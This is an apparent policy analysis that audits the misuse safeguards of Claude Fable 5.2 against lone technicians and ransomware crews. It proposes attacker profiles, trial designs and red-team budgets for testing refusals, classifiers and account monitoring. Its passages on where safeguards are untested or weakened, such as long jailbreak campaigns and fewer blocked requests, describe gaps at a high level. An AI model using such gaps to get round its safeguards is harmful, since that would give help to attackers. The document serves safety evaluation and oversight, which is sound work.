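The table below covers the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, with the technician as the attacker for biology and the ransomware crew for cyberattacks. The columns show whether each layer meets the three conditions for coverage: Anthropic names such an attacker, a trial has measured the attacker's uplift once past the layer, and testers have attacked the layer with that attacker's skill and time. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, so several entries rely on the September system card for Fable 5.1.

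| Layer | Named | Measured | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Partly: "individual users and relatively small teams", but only in recommendations for the industry | Partly: biologists with PhDs wrote plans and protocols, but technicians did no laboratory work | Partly: the September card scores single requests and longer conversations, not months of effort |
| Biology classifiers | Partly: the same wording; Anthropic's own plan is to stay at least as robust as its first classifiers | Partly: expert teams took part, but no technicians | Partly: early classifiers withstood long efforts at universal jailbreaks, which a technician may not need |
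| Cyber classifiers | Partly: no cyber threshold in the policy, but separate rules block some work that professionals do | Partly: tests scored the model itself, not criminals with and without it | Partly: Anthropic reports internal and outside testing; the card's summary omits the testers' skill and hours |
| Account monitoring | Partly: the same wording as for refusals | No: no known trial has followed trained people for months | Not public: no known test with people posing as slow, careful users |
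| Vetted access | Partly: "individual users" could include a dishonest customer, but the policy doesn't describe one | Partly: experts tested a model without the classifiers, much as a vetted biologist would use it | Not public: no known results from testers who applied under false pretences |
| Weight protection | Yes: the security standard names organised cybercriminals and terrorist organisations | Partly: the same expert tests apply, because a thief can leave out the classifiers | Not public: specialists simulated attacks, but Anthropic's 2025 account gave no success rates |

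The columns are more revealing than the rows because a reason that recurs down a column could affect every layer. Four entries in the first column depend on one phrase about individuals and small teams, which is broad enough to include the technician. The second column is more worrying because the lack of a trial with technicians affects every layer meant to keep biological help from them. If technicians gain more than written exercises with PhDs suggest, Anthropic will have underestimated the stakes at all of those layers.

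The newest measurements don't fill this gap, because they concern experts and the upper weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results from the November system card. In an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what figure would have crossed the threshold. Until Anthropic answers that, readers can see that uplift is growing but not how close it is to the threshold.

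More detail could improve some of the entries marked "partly." The September card's section on the robustness of cyber safeguards covers internal and outside testing separately. If the outside testers were experienced hackers who worked for several weeks, that entry should be "yes" for the ransomware crew. If they were automated programs or spent an afternoon on it, "partly" is too high a rating.

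### Mistakes that auditors make

A framework that doesn't mention an attacker has not necessarily excluded them. In his survey, Zhang enters "N/A" both for frameworks that don't discuss attackers in a field and for those that discuss the danger without describing who would cause it. An auditor should record an exclusion only where the developer states one, as Anthropic does for sophisticated insiders.

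Readers can just as easily mistake naming an attacker for testing safeguards against that attacker. The only "yes" in the table is for naming, and the same row has no public test results.

Auditors can also mistake a test of the model for a test of its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Such tests can show what a model can do and how it behaves, but they do not test the classifiers around it. Outside testers may receive a version with the model's safety training, a version without it, or both, so an auditor has to check which version produced each result.

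Published counts of blocked requests are another poor substitute for a test. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. The new cyber classifiers may still stop every attack that the old ones stopped. The requests they no longer block could plausibly all be harmless, since few people who ask about security are criminals. But if one blocked request in 10,000 came from a ransomware crew, the new classifiers could let all of those through and the total would hardly change.

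Claims that a new safeguard is as good as the last one need particular care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model's cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic makes a similar claim for Fable 5.2. If three successive versions each stopped 10% fewer skilled attacks than the one before, a difference that a small test could miss, the third would stop 27% fewer than the original. Claims that safeguards are "the same" can also be ambiguous. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 had the biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5, and an auditor would need to know whether that meant the safeguards before or after the August cuts.

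Comparing only one layer across models may also miss a change in another. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Its classifiers may be as robust as Fable 5.1's and still have to block more malicious requests, because the model itself refuses fewer.

Audits go out of date quickly. Anthropic reworded its upper weapons threshold five weeks after Zhang's survey. The models change even faster, and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1. An audit should therefore state the framework version, the model and the date of every test it uses.

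A result missing from a public report may exist but be secret. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and to try to give a brief reason for each, so an auditor can mark a redacted result "not public" and keep "no" for work that nobody appears to have done. Outsiders may not be able to check which label is right, because Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also plans to commission a third-party review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it with safeguards that any technician would find easy to bypass.

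## Changing a framework to cover moderately skilled attackers

A developer that finds gaps like those described in the audit of Claude Fable 5.2 can extend an existing threshold to cover trained people or add a separate threshold for them. It can also define its thresholds only by what the model can do, without mentioning attackers. Or it can keep its thresholds and test its safeguards against someone with a stated amount of skill, time and money.

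### Four possible changes

Extending an existing threshold takes the least rewriting. Anthropic could state that a "basic technical background" is a minimum, so that help to a technician would count towards CB-1 as much as help to a recent graduate. Amazon's cyber threshold already explicitly covers moderately skilled attackers.

The drawback is that trained people can use almost any help. A model that saves a technician a few days might reach the threshold, and the developer would then restrict every user for little benefit. Stating how much help counts would prevent this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to judge for themselves, and suggests that the industry agree on what they mean.

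A separate threshold for moderately skilled attackers lets a developer match its safeguards to them, for example by preparing for a few precise questions instead of dozens of basic ones. Microsoft's cyber thresholds come close to this. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker carry out highly destructive attacks, and one way to reach "Critical" is to help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities. The less skilled attacker appears at the higher level, presumably because he needs more help from the model. A threshold for technicians could likewise take effect before one for novices. But each new threshold needs its own trial and participants, and a vague one may not last. Anthropic removed the phrase "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" from its policy within about three months.

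Thresholds for hacking often describe what a model can do without mentioning an attacker. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold covers models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and one of Meta's covers the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. These thresholds apply whatever the attacker's skill, and developers can run the tests without recruiting anyone. Developers still have to define the targets, since the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as good security. This approach works less well in biology, because a person still has to do the laboratory work and testers have to make an assumption about that person's skill.

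Testing safeguards at a stated budget is the quickest change, because no one has to renegotiate a threshold. AISI already models threat actors using elicitation experiments, which try to draw out a model's full abilities. The weakness is that a developer may have no strong safeguards to test before its model reaches any threshold.

The invented five-step task from earlier shows how the choice matters. The table assumes each uplift threshold requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

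| Framework | Model that helps only with information | Model that also helps with hand skill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for novices | Not reached (0.5 points) | Reached (33 points) |
| Extended or separate threshold for technicians | Reached (24 points) | Reached (31 points) |
| Capability threshold: the model completes the task alone | Not reached | Not reached |
| Capability threshold: the model helps reliably with every information step | Reached | Reached |
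| Threshold for novices, plus safeguard tests at a technician's budget | Not reached, so no tests required | Reached, and tests required |

A capability threshold can protect against moderately skilled attackers, but only if whoever sets it has worked out which steps hold them up. For weapons, the safest combination is probably a threshold for help to trained people and safeguard tests run on the budget those people would have. For hacking, a capability threshold could replace the threshold for trained people, because a model can do much more of the work itself.

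### Fixing attacker profiles before testing

Zhang proposes that developers describe their attackers before they design tests. A developer would grade each attacker on Zhang's six attributes, publish the profiles in its framework, and treat them as commitments that limit its later choices. Each model's system card would then explain how the tests dealt with each attribute.

He bases this on the pre-analysis plans that medical researchers and economists file before they see their results. A plan stops them from choosing whichever analysis gives the most convenient answer. AI developers face a similar temptation. If a trial found that a model greatly helped technicians, a developer without a fixed profile could decide afterwards that the participants were too skilled to represent a realistic attacker.

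Under Zhang's proposal, an outside body would check the profiles whenever the framework changed, and check each new model's tests against them. It would also keep a public registry of profiles and results, with sensitive details removed, so that anyone could see which kinds of attacker nobody had tested for. He compares this to audits under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Such an audit could confirm that a developer had tested for the attacker it named, but not necessarily that it had named the right one.

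Some people object that companies worry about different attackers, so a shared scheme would constrain them. Zhang replies that companies can share a vocabulary without agreeing on the threats, and that the vocabulary would make their disagreements visible. He cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies had chosen different things to measure. This is a good argument for some common vocabulary, but not for his six attributes specifically.

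His advice on test design follows from the profiles. Testers playing someone who only uses chatbots should rely on prompts, while testers playing an expert should also retrain the model. If the attacker could already do part of a task, testers should supply that part, so that failure on it doesn't hide the model's help with the rest. Participants also need time to learn the tools before measurement starts.

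The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 guidance on cyberattacks also considers what the attacker is trying to do. It recommends detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerability, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Developers should state their assumptions about skills, tools and resources, and look for the stages where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. They can then use the scenarios to test their safeguards. It is unclear how firmly the Forum recommends some of this. In its dated report, the Forum wrote that companies "should" set out the stages of an attack, but in the web version it wrote that they "often" do.

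The Forum leaves open whether to measure the combined effect of many novices or one attacker's ability to carry out a large attack. A ransomware crew that uses AI to double its number of victims fits neither description well, so a developer would need a separate scenario for it.

CSIS recommends that testers also record what a model doesn't change, such as physical obstacles and human work. Its list includes the harmful outcome, the attacker's existing resources, the obstacle that the model weakens, and any benefit to defenders. A tester with only Zhang's profile would know whom to recruit, but not what task to give them or what result would be alarming.

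### What the EU code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers that sign it to specify which potential thieves their security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state. The code defines these outsiders in almost the same terms as RAND's OC3, including the ten professionals and a budget of up to €1 million.

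The code is much less precise about people who misuse a model through an ordinary account. Developers must write "appropriate" risk scenarios, but can decide how detailed to make them. They must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, but the tiers don't have to mention attackers. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and retraining. This requirement doesn't specify the attacker's skill, time or money.

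The code does list the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. Its description of weapons risks includes making attacks more damaging as well as easier to attempt, so it covers help to people who are already skilled. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires testers to use elicitation methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers. A developer would find it hard to do this without deciding who those misusers are.

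Developers have to give the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework and a report on each model. In the report, they must explain how they tested the model, how its scores compare with people's where such comparisons exist, and what limitations the safeguards have. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. A developer could use this requirement to commit itself in advance, for example by naming the result in a trial with technicians that would make it reconsider the release. The public may learn much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers should publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks.

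A regulator can describe an attacker in numbers without listing every possible criminal, as the definition of an outside thief shows. A similar definition for people who misuse AI would take only a few more lines.

### A model threshold for the lone technician

The text below shows what a checkable commitment could look like. Its figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to defend its own.

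> Threshold T covers one trained person working alone. She has a biology degree and five to ten years of routine laboratory work, but has never designed a research project or worked on weapons. She uses AI through ordinary chat accounts, and has $500 and 2,000 hours over one year for the project. We treat a model as having reached T unless a trial shows that the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in such people's success rate lies below 15 percentage points. For the trial, we will recruit at least 300 people who match the profile's training and experience with AI, and assign them at random to two equal groups. One group will use the model without safeguards, and the other will use the internet and AI models released before 2024. Everyone will have 160 hours in a basic laboratory to plan and complete a harmless project, which independent biosecurity specialists will choose to resemble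 the difficult parts of a dangerous one. We will release a model that has reached T only if at least 30 testers who match the profile all fail to get past its safeguards. Each tester will have 200 hours over three months, $500 and an ordinary account, and will succeed by obtaining usable answers to any three questions on a confidential list before we close the account. The same safeguards must block no more than 2% of a separate set of ordinary laboratory questions. We will register this plan before testing starts and publish the results, whatever they are. An independent reviewer will see the project, the questions and the full data.

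The second clause puts the burden of proof on the developer. Small trials often miss real uplift, so under the usual approach a developer benefits from recruiting too few people. Under this clause, the model stays above the threshold if the trial is too small.

Suppose 30% of technicians succeed without the model, and having the model doesn't change that rate. With about 147 people in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of showing that the model raises the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. If the model raised the rate by five points, the developer would need about 344 people in each group for the same chance.

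At an assumed $50 an hour, paying the trial's 300 people for 160 hours each would cost $2.4 million, before laboratory costs. Zhang asks whether developers should budget for such tests as seriously as they do for cybersecurity. A developer that found the trial too expensive could skip it, treat T as reached and apply the safeguards directly, much as Anthropic did when it protected Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Paying the 30 testers at the same rate would cost $300,000.

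A pass would support a narrower claim than "the technician can't get through". If none of 30 testers succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate for such people in 200 hours is below about 10%. But the technician has 2,000 hours. If her chance of success stayed the same in every 200-hour period, a 10% chance would grow to about 65% over the year. Her actual chance might be lower, because a longer campaign gives the developer more time to close her account, or higher, because she would learn from her failures. The developer should therefore report how many hours the testers had alongside how many the attacker would have, and let some testers continue for longer.

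The trial differs from her situation in other ways. It supplies a laboratory, so it may overstate what she could do after leaving her job. Its 160 hours may be too few to show benefits that would appear over a year of work. If the developer stated these differences in advance, critics could argue about particular figures instead of guessing what it meant by "moderate".

### Defences outside the model

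Some defences work even if an attacker has an altered open-weight model or a jailbreak that nobody else knows about. Each of these defences blocks a particular step in an attack, so it works only against attackers who need that step.

| Defence | Lone technician | Small funded group | Ransomware crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Reaches her if she has to order material, but her employer's name may help her pass | Reaches it, and a new laboratory has little record to show | Doesn't reach it |
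| Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments | Can limit the harm after an attack | Can limit the harm after an attack | Don't reach it |
| Faster software patching | Doesn't reach her | Doesn't reach it | Stops attacks through repaired flaws, but not stolen passwords |

Companies that screen orders check the genetic sequence as well as the customer. CSIS wants the American screening framework to cover public and private laboratories. It reports that the framework dates from 2023 and that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Screening wouldn't stop a technician who could take material from her workplace, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters apparently did. Controlling stored samples is a better defence in that case.

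Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures don't depend on identifying the attacker, so they also help against state programs and natural outbreaks. CSIS recommends investing in AI-assisted surveillance and in vaccines and treatments that manufacturers can adapt quickly. These defences limit the number of victims but can't prevent the first infections.

Patching is more useful against the ransomware crew, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that recent AI-assisted attackers had exploited only known weaknesses. If the crew can exploit a newly announced flaw after five days, a company that cuts its repair time from 30 days to ten reduces its exposure from 25 days to five. AI can speed up patching. CSIS reports that systems in a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

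A patch still protects only those who install it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced AI defences may be available mainly to organisations with plenty of money, which would leave small hospitals and water companies exposed. Patching also doesn't fix default passwords, which CyberAv3ngers probably used. And it can't stop a contractor from using a flaw that its government client supplied and the software's maker doesn't know about, at least until someone else discovers it. CSIS suggests a shared clearinghouse for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which would make such flaws less useful over time.

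### Objections to naming trained attackers

Safeguards against attackers with a technician's skills could make AI less useful to legitimate technicians. Suppose a million technicians use a model and one is an attacker. A safeguard that wrongly blocked 2% of the legitimate users would block about 20,000 people to stop at most one attacker. Even with any plausible improvement in accuracy, most of the blocked users would still be legitimate.

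This is a good reason to limit what safeguards block, but not to leave technicians out of the tests. A developer can measure how much a model helps technicians without treating every technician as a suspect. If the help is small, the results could justify looser restrictions. If it is large, the fifth clause of the model text limits the burden on legitimate users. The EU code similarly encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, though it acknowledges that this precision takes more work.

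Vetted access can further reduce the burden on legitimate users, but some will benefit less than others. The Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff or money to meet strict requirements, while dishonest applicants can invent credentials. Developers could offer small laboratories a simpler application for access to a narrower set of subjects, though each additional application route gives attackers another way to try to gain access.

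Critics could also say that finer tiers imply more precision than the evidence supports. This would be true if a developer presented "five to ten years of laboratory work" as a finding about real attackers, because almost nobody has recorded how much experience they have. The model text uses the range as a test condition. Car safety testers choose a crash speed without claiming that most accidents happen at that speed, and their results are useful because others can repeat the test. Replacing the numbers with "moderately skilled" would leave the uncertainty in place and let each tester choose different numbers, often without saying so.

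A more serious problem is that a developer might prepare for one profile and neglect similar ones, such as a technician whose friend can write software. An independent reviewer could add a second profile and reveal it only after the developer has finished its safeguards. The reviewer could also vary one attribute at a time, for example by giving some testers $5,000 instead of $500. If the extra money made little difference, the exact boundary between tiers would matter less.

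Publishing a profile could also help attackers. A technician would learn little from the description, because she already knows her own training and savings. The test results are more sensitive, because a list of the questions that got past the safeguards, or of the steps where participants most needed help, could show her where to concentrate her effort. Even if only the 200-hour budget were published, she might infer that nobody has tested the safeguards for longer.

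Zhang would remove dangerous details from the public registry, and CSIS wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions. The model text likewise keeps the project and questions confidential. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer about whether the project was realistic and the questions were hard enough, so the reviewer's independence and expertise would matter as much as the published figures. Developers can usually publish the hours and success rates, as Anthropic did after its jailbreak challenge. If testers get through, the developer could withhold the details until it has fixed the weakness.
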